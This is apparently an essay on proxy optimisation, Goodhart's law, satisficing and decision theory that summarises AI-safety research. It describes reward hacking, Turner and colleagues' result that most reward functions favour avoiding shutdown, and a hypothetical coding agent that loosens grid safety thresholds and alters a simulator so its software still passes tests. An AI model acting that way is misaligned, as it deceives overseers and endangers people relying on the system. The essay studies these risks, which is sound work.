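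When *w* rises from 0.79 to 0.81, the agent gives up all 4 units of the second criterion for 1 more unit of the first. This raises its score very little, since at *w* = 0.81 the point (6, 0) scores 4.86 and (5, 4) scores 4.81. An agent that is nearly optimal by its own score could therefore be at either corner.

On a smoothly curved frontier, the choice changes smoothly with the weights. If the frontier is a quarter circle around (0, 0), the best point lies in the direction of the weights, so turning the weights by one degree turns the choice by one degree. Weights that are 6 degrees off give a true score only about half a per cent below the best, though a large error still lowers it substantially. On a polytope, a 6-degree error often doesn't lower the score at all, but occasionally it makes the choice jump to another vertex.

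A convex objective also has a maximiser at an extreme point. Its value at a mixture is never higher than the average of its values at the points being mixed, so at least one of those points does at least as well as the mixture. The sum of squares, for example, is 41 at (5, 4) and 36 at the other two corners. *Reduced Forms* (Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev, 2026) applies this to auctions, where the seller chooses each bidder's probability of winning. If bidders can invest beforehand to make the good more valuable to themselves, the seller's revenue is often convex in these probabilities. Some extreme point is then optimal, and the seller can reach it by scoring each bidder and selling to the one with the highest score. With risk-averse bidders, revenue may peak at an intermediate probability, so the best auction may give the top-ranked bidder only a chance of getting the good.

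### Policies as corners

Decisions over many steps have the same geometry. Suppose an agent moves among finitely many states, with finitely many actions, and discounts each step by a factor γ between 0 and 1. For each state *s* and action *a*, let

*η*(*s*, *a*) = Σₜ γᵗ × P(the agent is in *s* and takes *a* at step *t*).

*η*(*s*, *a*) is how often the agent takes *a* in *s*, with later steps counting for less. If the agent receives reward *R*(*s*, *a*) each time, its expected discounted reward is the sum of *η*(*s*, *a*)*R*(*s*, *a*) over all states and actions. This is a weighted sum of the coordinates *η*(*s*, *a*), with the rewards as weights.

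*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves that the achievable lists of frequencies form a polytope whose corners all come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Almost every reward function therefore selects one of these corners, as with weights on several objectives.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses rewards that depend only on the state, so it counts visits to states. It calls a policy's list of visits *non-dominated* if, for some reward function and discount factor, the list earns strictly more than every other list. Geometrically, a non-dominated list is an exposed point. One of the paper's examples amounts to an agent that starts in room 1 and can stay in either room or move to the other. With γ = 1/2, the agent's discounted visits are as follows.

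| Policy | Visits to room 1 | Visits to room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in room 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Move to room 2 and stay there | 1 | 1 |
| Alternate between the rooms | 4/3 | 2/3 |

Alternating gives the same visits as a mixture of the other two policies, with probability 1/3 on staying, so no reward that depends only on the room can make it the only best policy. If rewards may also depend on actions, rewarding the agent for each move does make alternating the only best policy.

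A policy can be non-dominated in the sense of Turner and colleagues and still be Pareto dominated on the things someone actually wants, because the rewards in their definition may be negative. Suppose each visit to room 1 yields an apple and an orange, and room 2 yields nothing. Moving to room 2 then yields one of each fruit, while staying put yields two of each, so moving is Pareto dominated for anyone who likes fruit. Yet moving is non-dominated in their sense, because it is the only best policy if each visit to room 1 earns −1. If the criteria are instead the numbers of visits to each room, no policy is Pareto dominated, because the visits always add up to 2.

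Turner and colleagues use these exposed points to predict behaviour when the rewards are unknown. If one door leads to a copy of everything behind another door, plus something more, more reward functions favour the first door than the second. They prove that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions favour keeping options open. For example, suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets an average reward of 1/2 per step, while an agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there gets 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

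These theorems concern optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave extending them to trained agents for later work. Designers also do not choose reward functions at random, so the proportion of reward functions that favour an action is not the probability that a real agent will take it.

### A proxy with the wrong weights

A *proxy* is a measure used in place of a goal that is hard to specify or measure. In the example with three corners, suppose the true goal is the plain sum of the two criteria, but the proxy gives the second criterion only one tenth of its weight in that sum. An agent that starts at (0, 6) and always moves in the direction that increases the proxy fastest will follow the frontier.

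| Point on the path | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 6) | 0.6 | 6 |
| (5, 4) | 5.4 | 9 |
| (6, 0) | 6 | 6 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together. On the second edge, the agent gains another 0.6 on the proxy but loses all 3 units of true value it had achieved. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a good measure tends to stop being good when people make it a target.

Pareto efficiency does not protect against wrong weights. Every point on this path is Pareto optimal, so an inspector who looked only for dominated choices would find nothing wrong with the agent at (6, 0).

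Karwowski and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to the boundary of the feasible set. Suppose the agent can also reach every point below the frontier with nonnegative coordinates, and starts at (2, 2). It first moves in the direction of the proxy's weights, (1, 0.1). This direction is about 39 degrees from the true weights, (1, 1), and the true value rises whenever that angle is below 90 degrees. At about (5.4, 2.3), where the true value is 7.8, the agent reaches the frontier and has to turn. The proxy now rises fastest along the edge to (6, 0), and the true value falls to 6. A polytope with many sides forces many turns, and the true value can start to fall after any of them.

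To see how common this is, the researchers generated small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. They drew pairs of random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two to get proxies at different distances from the true reward. As they increased the optimisation pressure, the true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments. That figure counts drops of any size and depends on how they generated the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often real training goes wrong.

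They also derived a rule for stopping early. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy's weights and the true weights is at most *θ*. A move is sure to improve the true goal only if it raises the proxy steeply enough. The agent should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin *θ* times the length of the proxy's weight vector. In the example this threshold is about 0.64. The edge from (0, 6) to (5, 4) gains 0.89 per unit and the next edge gains 0.15, so the agent stops at (5, 4), the best point. If it starts at (2, 2), it stops at (5.4, 2.3), which avoids the fall but misses the best point.

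The rule prevented a drop in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the environment, because it guards against drops under goals that may not be the real one. If the second criterion's true weight were 0.2, moving from (5, 4) to (6, 0) would raise the true value from 5.8 to 6, but the rule would forbid it. In the random networks the average loss was about 10 per cent, though half of the runs lost less than 0.2 per cent. If the designer's bound on the angle is wrong, the rule may not prevent a drop.

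In this model the proxy is equally wrong everywhere, and only the boundary changes the agent's direction. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a different problem in language models. A learned evaluator may agree with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation then pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. This error grows as the agent moves, so a single angle between two weight vectors cannot describe it.

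### Goals left out of the objective

A designer may also leave out a criterion, which gives it a weight of zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an agent that divides limited resources among several attributes its designer values, using a proxy that includes only some of them. They prove that if the agent settles on an allocation, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were higher, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

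Their example is a content recommendation system. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, the system starts with diversity and well-being high, and the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality.

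| Revenue, quality, diversity, well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The frontier here is part of a sphere, so the choice would move smoothly as the weights change, but this smoothness doesn't help when two of the weights are zero. The final point is again Pareto optimal, although its true value is lower than that of the system's starting point.

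Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask when the loss has no limit. Suppose that, for every level of true value, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level is closed and bounded. If an attribute missing from the proxy can also fall far enough, then optimising the proxy eventually pushes the true value below any given level. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, because the agent keeps giving up what has become scarce to gain more of what is already plentiful. The condition fails if the true value is *x*₁ + *x*₂ and the only constraint is *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 10. An agent that maximises *x*₁ can then push *x*₂ down without limit while the true value stays at 10.

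One remedy is to forbid the agent to change unmentioned attributes. In the recommendation example, this prevents both the fall and the rise, because revenue and quality can't improve while diversity and well-being both stay at 7. Another is to keep updating the proxy so that it mentions the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. At the start these are revenue and quality, and the designers would stop the system at (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four attributes matter equally. This works only if the system wastes no resources, changes slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with their corrections.

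### When does optimising a proxy do harm?

Wrong weights can be harmless. If the proxy in the three-corner example gave the second criterion a weight of one half instead of one tenth, the agent would still choose (5, 4), however hard it optimised.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies optimisation without assuming a particular feasible set. An option's proxy score is its true value plus a discrepancy, and stronger optimisation means keeping only options whose proxy score exceeds a higher threshold. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how common extreme discrepancies are. It calls Goodhart's law *weak* if over-optimising the proxy is useless for the goal and *strong* if it is harmful.

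In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) allow the discrepancy to depend on the true value. They first suppose that both are normally distributed and that the true value varies more. The average true value of the selected options then rises without limit as the threshold rises. For example, if the true value has variance 4 and an independent discrepancy has variance 1, the average is roughly 0.8 times the threshold when the threshold is high. Among the selected options, the correlation between proxy and true value shrinks towards zero, so the proxy becomes a poor guide for ranking them. They call this case *benign* because selecting on the proxy still raises the average true value.

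In another example, extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme true values, and large discrepancies tend to accompany small true values. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected options falls to zero, the lowest possible value. Majka and El-Mhamdi built this dependence into the example, so it proves that a collapse can happen but not that it is typical.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent will normally cause harm if it optimises a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. The paper imagines a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid, with a proxy based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still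 passes the tests. An incompetent agent would be unlikely to get such changes accepted. The designer could forbid these tricks, but there are too many others to list in advance.

Their theorem gives a minimum for how much information a safe proxy must contain about the designer's preferences. This minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The second grows as any given outcome becomes harder to bring about, because the proxy must then cover many alternatives. Suppose true values run up to 1, performance below 0.5 counts as catastrophic, and optimising an arbitrary goal would score about 0.001. The first factor is then about 4 bits. If even a capable agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about any particular outcome, the proxy needs at least about 4 million bits.

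The proof assumes that each outcome's value is independent of every other's, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues call this a limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value. They argue that the required information would often still be enormous, but that depends on how broad the groups are. People can judge many unfamiliar outcomes from a few principles, and if a proxy can capture those principles, the minimum information required could be much lower.

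### What keeps agents away from corners

An agent reaches the best corner for its proxy only if its search succeeds. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, list three reasons why training falls short of the optimum. The model may be unable to represent the best behaviour, the training data are finite, and the training algorithm stops before it finds the best model available. These errors add a second gap between what the designer wants and what the system does, so they don't make the proxy safer. Maier and colleagues also argue that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will turn harmful. A designer can find a safe stopping point with the rule of Karwowski and colleagues, but only if they can bound the angle between the proxy and the true goal. Maier and colleagues doubt that anyone can characterise the gap between proxy and goal for general-purpose AI.

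Designers can also hold an agent back deliberately through *regularisation*, which adds a penalty to the objective, for example for moving far from a baseline policy. With a common form of this penalty, the agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to its baseline probability times e^(*λ* × proxy), where *λ* is the optimisation pressure. The results for the three-corner example with equal baseline probabilities are as follows.

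| Pressure *λ* | Probability of (5, 4) | Probability of (6, 0) | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 7.24 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 6.69 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 6.01 |

Moderate optimisation pressure gives the best result. Marklund and colleagues call this *Goldilocks' law* and prove a general version. For any limit on how much information a proxy may contain, however small, some proxy within that limit does better on average than any policy chosen without information, provided it is optimised with the right amount of pressure. The only condition is that the policies tied for best without information don't always turn out equally well. The theorem doesn't specify the right amount of pressure.

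At a pressure of 0.4, the agent's average payoffs are about (5.2, 2.0). This point is inefficient, because a mixture of (5, 4) and (6, 0) would yield 5.2 on the first criterion and 3.2 on the second. But its true value is 7.24, whereas maximising the proxy would take the agent to the efficient corner (6, 0), which has a true value of 6. An inefficient agent can therefore serve the true goal better than an efficient one when the proxy's weights are wrong.

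The best point for a nonlinear objective can also lie between corners. An agent that maximises the smaller of the two criteria chooses about (4.3, 4.3), part of the way along the first edge. Karwowski and colleagues propose maximising the worst result over all goals within a given angle of the proxy, with weight vectors of equal length. In the example, with an angle of 39 degrees, this selects about (5.85, 0.59), where the true value is only 6.4, because the possible goals include some that give the second criterion negative weight. An agent that guards against every goal within the angle can therefore end up far from the best point for the true goal.

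Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use correlation instead of an angle. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of *r* over the states and actions that a trusted reference policy visits. Let *g* be the new policy's gain on the proxy over the reference policy, in standard deviations, and let χ² measure how far its visit frequencies differ from the reference policy's. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

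*rg* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *g*²).

Their method trains the agent to maximise this lower bound. If *g* is 1 and χ² is 2, a correlation of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.2. With a correlation of 0.5, the true reward could fall by 0.37.

In tests on five environments, agents trained this way had better worst-case returns than agents trained with an earlier method that maximises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The new method optimises the worst case directly, but its average reward was also higher over a wide range of correlations. The guarantee fails if the agent does something the reference policy never does, because the correlation then puts no limit on how bad the true reward could be.

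## Must a rational agent claim all the value it can?

An agent that gives its objectives slightly wrong weights can serve the true goal better by not fully optimising for those weights. Some economists and philosophers think settling for less can be rational even when the agent is right about what it wants, because finding something better takes time and effort or because the agent already has enough.

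### Stopping a search early

The American economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough. A satisficer sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. Simon thought this described people and organisations better than maximising does, because they rarely have the time or computing power to find the best option.

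*We Are Optimizers* uses the sale of a house to distinguish an optimiser, who picks the best possible price, from a satisficer, who stops looking once a price is good enough. Suppose buyers come one at a time and each costs the seller $2,000 to find. Each offers between $300,000 and $400,000, with every amount equally likely, and the seller can't go back to an offer she has refused.

| Lowest offer she accepts | Average number of buyers | Average price | Average search cost | Average left over |
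|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 1 | $350,000 | $2,000 | $348,000 |
| $360,000 | 2.5 | $380,000 | $5,000 | $375,000 |
| $380,000 | 5 | $390,000 | $10,000 | $380,000 |
| $395,000 | 20 | $397,500 | $40,000 | $357,500 |

The best threshold is $380,000. If the seller has an offer of that much, the next buyer has a one in five chance of beating it, by $10,000 on average. Looking for one more buyer therefore gains her $2,000 on average, which is exactly what the search costs.

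If we count price and search cost as separate criteria, none of these policies dominates another. Each is best for some cost of finding a buyer. If that cost were only $125, for example, she should hold out for $395,000. Someone who saw only the sale price, not her search costs, might think she had given up too soon.

In this example satisficing is just a way of maximising, and the seller needs to know how offers are distributed to set her threshold. Working that out takes effort too, and so does deciding how much effort to spend on it. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, say Simon's work describes real decision-makers but gives no general account of how a limited agent ought to decide. They propose *bounded optimality*, which requires the best program the agent's machine can run. The designer then does the maximising, and the program need not calculate whether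 its own thinking is worthwhile.

### Turning down a free improvement

In *How to think about satisficing* (2017), Tucker reports a consensus that people who don't know all their options can appropriately take the best one they know of, as long as it is good enough. The harder case is an agent that knows all its options and how they rank, and could take the best one without giving anything up.

The philosopher Michael Slote holds that a rational agent may take less value than it could. He thinks someone who has had a good lunch can rationally turn down a free snack she would enjoy because she is fine as she is, even if she isn't dieting or saving her appetite for dinner.

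The standard objection is that her reason, "I have enough", doesn't favour refusing the snack. She would have enough whether or not she ate it, and she would enjoy eating it. Philip Pettit, replying to Slote in their 1984 symposium *Satisficing consequentialism*, accepts that there can be good, if inconclusive, reasons for a policy of satisficing, but he thinks satisficing is irrational without such a reason.

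The philosopher Ben Bradley objects to satisficing as a moral rule because it allows people to prevent good things for no reason. Suppose any outcome worth at least 8 is good enough, and the outcome will be worth 10 if nobody interferes. The rule allows someone to act to reduce the value to 8, even if nobody benefits. A defender could revise the rule to let people decline to improve an outcome but not make it worse. The rule would then depend on more than whether the outcome is good enough.

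Tucker thinks defenders and critics of satisficing have often been arguing about different things. He uses *motivated submaximisation* for aiming at the best but taking less because of a competing consideration. A satisficer, in his sense, rejects the better option because the merely good enough one already gives her what she really wants. He finds that satisficing's supposed defenders mostly defend motivated submaximisation, while critics mostly attack satisficing, so satisficing itself has little defence.

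Slote's snacker may be a case of motivated submaximisation. Slote grants that a moderate person always has some reason to take more, but holds that not needing more counts against it. If not needing more matters to her for its own sake, it is another criterion, and refusing the snack is not a dominated choice. Otherwise, it is hard to see what favours refusing. The example therefore works better as a warning to observers against assuming that she cares only about enjoyment. But an observer who adds a new criterion whenever an agent passes something up will never find a mistake, just as any behaviour maximises some utility function if utility can depend on anything.

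How plausible satisficing seems also depends on which good is being promoted. In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Thomas Hurka considers the view that our duty to promote something good ends once there is enough of it. This view is more attractive for happiness than for developing one's talents. We may have a duty to help people become reasonably happy but no duty to make them ecstatic. But a Bach or an Einstein could reach any ordinary threshold of achievement with little effort, and we would not usually say that his duty to develop his talents ended there.

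### Menus with no best option

Suppose someone offers to pay an agent any finite sum it names. It could always have named a larger sum, so every choice is dominated. A rule against dominated choices would therefore forbid naming any sum, but refusing to name one is worse because the agent gets nothing.

The same problem can arise when the payoffs are limited. If the agent may name any sum below $1,000, including fractions of a cent, there is no largest sum. The earlier theorems about efficient points often assumed a closed and bounded feasible set, which rules out menus like these. *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality* concludes that anyone who assumes a perfectly rational agent must first prove that one can exist for the problems in question. The proof is straightforward if there are finitely many options, each with a finite utility.

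The philosopher John Pollock imagined a wine that gets better every day forever. Suppose its owner is immortal. Every date for opening the bottle is dominated, because waiting one more day would be better. If she rejects every dominated date, she never drinks the wine, which is worse than drinking it even on the first day.

Philosophers disagree about what such an agent should do. Roy Sorensen argues that without a best option, any choice is irrational. But if naming $1 and naming $1 billion are both irrational, the agent still needs another standard to choose between them. Many others, including Pollock and Slote, think it is rational to choose an option that is good enough. That view permits naming $1 billion but leaves open how much is good enough.

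One could instead forbid a dominated option only if some undominated option dominates it. On a finite menu, this rule forbids the same choices as a ban on all dominated options, because repeatedly moving from a dominated option to one that dominates it eventually leads to an undominated one. When the agent can name any sum, however, every option is dominated, so the rule allows it to name $1.

It may be enough to come close to the upper limit. An agent that may name any sum below $1,000 can get within a cent of the limit by naming $999.99. An agent that may name any sum at all can also come close if its utility for money is bounded. For instance, if *x* dollars have utility *x*/(*x* + 1,000,000), naming a trillion dollars comes within a millionth of the upper limit of 1. If utility grows without limit, no choice comes close because there is no upper limit to approach.

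In practice, costs and risks often mean that there is a best option. If the wine is worth *n* on day *n* and its owner has a 1 per cent chance of dying each night, days 99 and 100 are equally good and better than any other. Menus where the rule can't be followed are therefore rare, but they show that it can't be an unconditional requirement of rationality.

Cases with no best option give little support to Slote's snacker, who turns down a snack he would enjoy. If someone can have any sum she names and names a billion dollars, she gets less than she could have had, but that would be true of any sum. The snacker can avoid this by taking the snack.

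### When dominance and winning come apart

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, an agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

| | The predictor expected one box | The predictor expected both |
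|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either column, so it dominates taking one. Yet people who take one box usually leave with $1,000,000, and those who take both usually get only $1,000.

Everyone agrees that reasoning from dominance needs some condition on how states relate to acts. Suppose a farmer can pay $200 for a fence to protect a crop worth $5,000 from deer. Whether or not the deer eat the crop, she is $200 better off without the fence. By this reasoning, nobody should ever build a fence. The reasoning ignores the fence's effect on the chance that the deer eat the crop. If the fence cuts that chance from 60 per cent to 5 per cent, the farmer can expect $4,550 with it and only $2,000 without it.

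To use dominance properly, she has to choose states that the fence doesn't affect, such as ones that specify what the deer would do both with and without a fence. In one of these states, the deer would eat an unfenced crop but leave a fenced one alone. The fence is worth $4,800 in that state, so going without it is no longer dominant.

In Newcomb's problem, the two sides disagree about what "independent" should mean. Causal decision theorists require only that the act not cause the state. The million is already there or not, so on their view dominance applies and the agent should take both boxes. If *p* is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is.

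Evidential decision theorists also require that the act not be evidence about the state, and here it is strong evidence. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, they expect $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both. By this calculation, taking one box is better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

One-boxers and two-boxers accuse each other of leaving money unclaimed. Two-boxers say that the one-boxer gave up $1,000 that could have been taken without changing what was in the opaque box. One-boxers say that the two-boxer missed out on nearly $1 million. Two-boxers answer that the million was never available to them, because the predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose badly.

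One-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem disagree about the feasible set. Two-boxers think the agent is choosing either between $0 and $1,000 or between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and should take the larger sum in both cases. For one-boxers, an agent facing a perfect predictor can only end up with $1,000 or $1,000,000, because the other two outcomes require the predictor to be wrong.

If the agent can bind itself before the predictor examines it, both sides say it should bind itself to take one box, because that causes the million to be there. If the agent can still change its mind once the boxes are filled, they disagree about whether it should take one box. As with Garrabrant's couple, whether the agent has wasted anything depends on when we judge its policy.

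*Dominance in Decision Theory*, a thesis from the Australian National University, defends rejecting statewise dominance, the principle that an act is better if it is better in every state. Hare's opaque boxes gave some reason to look beyond states, since comparing the boxes state by state gives the extra dollar no weight. One alternative is *stochastic dominance*, which compares only the chances of getting at least a given amount. An agent that uses it can reject statewise dominance and still refuse a gamble that offers a worse chance of reaching each amount.

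Stochastic dominance doesn't settle Newcomb's problem. If we treat the act as evidence of the prediction and the predictor is perfect, taking one box gives a sure $1,000,000 and taking both gives a sure $1,000, so taking one dominates. If the predictor is right only 99 per cent of the time, neither act dominates, because taking both boxes guarantees at least $1,000 and taking one doesn't. If we use the two-boxer's probabilities, on which the act makes no difference to the chance that the million is there, taking both dominates.

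### Testing strategies that promise more

Limited reasoners have a further problem with dominance. Suppose an agent can take a sure 0.6 or an option that pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. The digit is a mathematical fact, so there is only one possible world. If the digit is 1, taking 0.6 is dominated. But nobody can feasibly calculate the digit, and taking 0.6 seems sensible.

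Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a standard that such an agent can meet. It judges the agent over an endless sequence of decisions rather than on a single choice. Each decision has finitely many options. In every round, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given, and the theory doesn't require there to be a fact about this.

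The agent considers a collection of *hypotheses*, such as all those that a computer can evaluate within a given time. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. To test a hypothesis, the agent has to take the recommended option. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over all its tests, of the reward minus the promise. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

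- It does not overestimate. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- It covers every hypothesis. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it, and its record over those rounds must fall without limit.

The agent can therefore ignore a hypothesis that promises more than the agent's own estimate only if it has a growing record of that hypothesis's broken promises. Neither condition is enough alone. Without coverage, an agent could always choose badly as long as it expected little. Without the ban on overestimating, it could estimate 1 in every round, and no hypothesis could ever promise more.

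For example, suppose that in each round the agent can take a known amount *x* or bet on a new, remote digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends taking *x* and promises exactly *x*, so its record is always zero. The agent therefore can't keep rejecting it, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least *x*. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bets pay 0.5 on average, so this hypothesis's record rises and the agent can't keep rejecting it either.

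The same is true of promises as close to 0.5 as we like. In the long run, the agent must therefore expect, and on average receive, at least the larger of *x* and 0.5. If *x* alternates between 0.3 and 0.8, the agent must average at least 0.65. It can do that only by betting on the digit when *x* is 0.3 and taking the sure amount when *x* is 0.8, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by running an auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis can bid only up to its budget. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that bids too much runs out of money, but a small allowance lets it bid again later.

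In one version, the first hypothesis on the list receives an allowance of 1/*n* in round *n*, which totals about 7.5 over the first thousand rounds and 14.4 over the first million. If the hypothesis always promises 0.9 for bets that pay 0.5 on average, each test at its full promise uses up 0.4 of its allowance. The allowance therefore covers about 19 such tests in the first thousand rounds and 36 in the first million. The tests never stop, but they become so rare that they hardly affect the agent's average reward.

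The theory guarantees that if the agent can efficiently identify, in each decision, an option that pays at least some known amount, its long-run average reward will be at least the average of those amounts. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as protection against schemes to extract money from the agent. The theory also guarantees that if an option's payoffs are unpredictable given the agent's computing power, the agent will average at least their mean in the long run.

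These guarantees hold even when every choice looks like a mistake. In one example, an agent can take a sure 1/2 or an option that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure 1/2 and pays 0 otherwise. If the agent takes the 1/2, the other option would have paid 1, but if it takes the other option, it gets nothing. An agent that knew all the consequences of its own program could not consistently choose the better option. The boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 1/2 almost every time, because a hypothesis that recommends it with an estimated payoff of 1/2 is always accurate.

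In repeated versions of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns to take one box. If the predictor is perfect, a hypothesis that recommends one box and promises $1,000,000 is always right, while one that recommends both boxes and promises $1,001,000 yields only $1,000 each time the agent tests it. This won't persuade a two-boxer, who thinks the agent should compare what it got with what the other choice would have paid in the same round. The agent learns only from the rewards it receives, so it never observes the extra $1,000 that the two-boxer says it left behind.

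The standard avoids a weakness of Simon's fixed aspiration level. A satisficer with a low aspiration may never find out that it could do better, but this agent can settle for what it has only if it keeps checking strategies that promise more. However, the guarantees hold only in the long run. They don't rule out any particular choice in the first million rounds, and they don't help someone who faces a decision once. The agent also needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests.

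The theory is also limited because its standard depends only on the immediate reward of each choice, not on how that choice affects later decisions. An agent can therefore walk into a trap and still meet the standard. Leike and Hutter saw the same weakness in comparing an agent only with the best it could still do.

The standard also doesn't stop a group of such agents from wasting value. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of them playing a game repeatedly can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 0.75, mutual defection gives each 0.25, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets 0. The two agents can learn to cooperate nearly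 all the time, which gives each about 0.75, but they can also settle near a pattern in which both cooperate in 1 per cent of rounds and defect in the rest, which gives each about 0.255.
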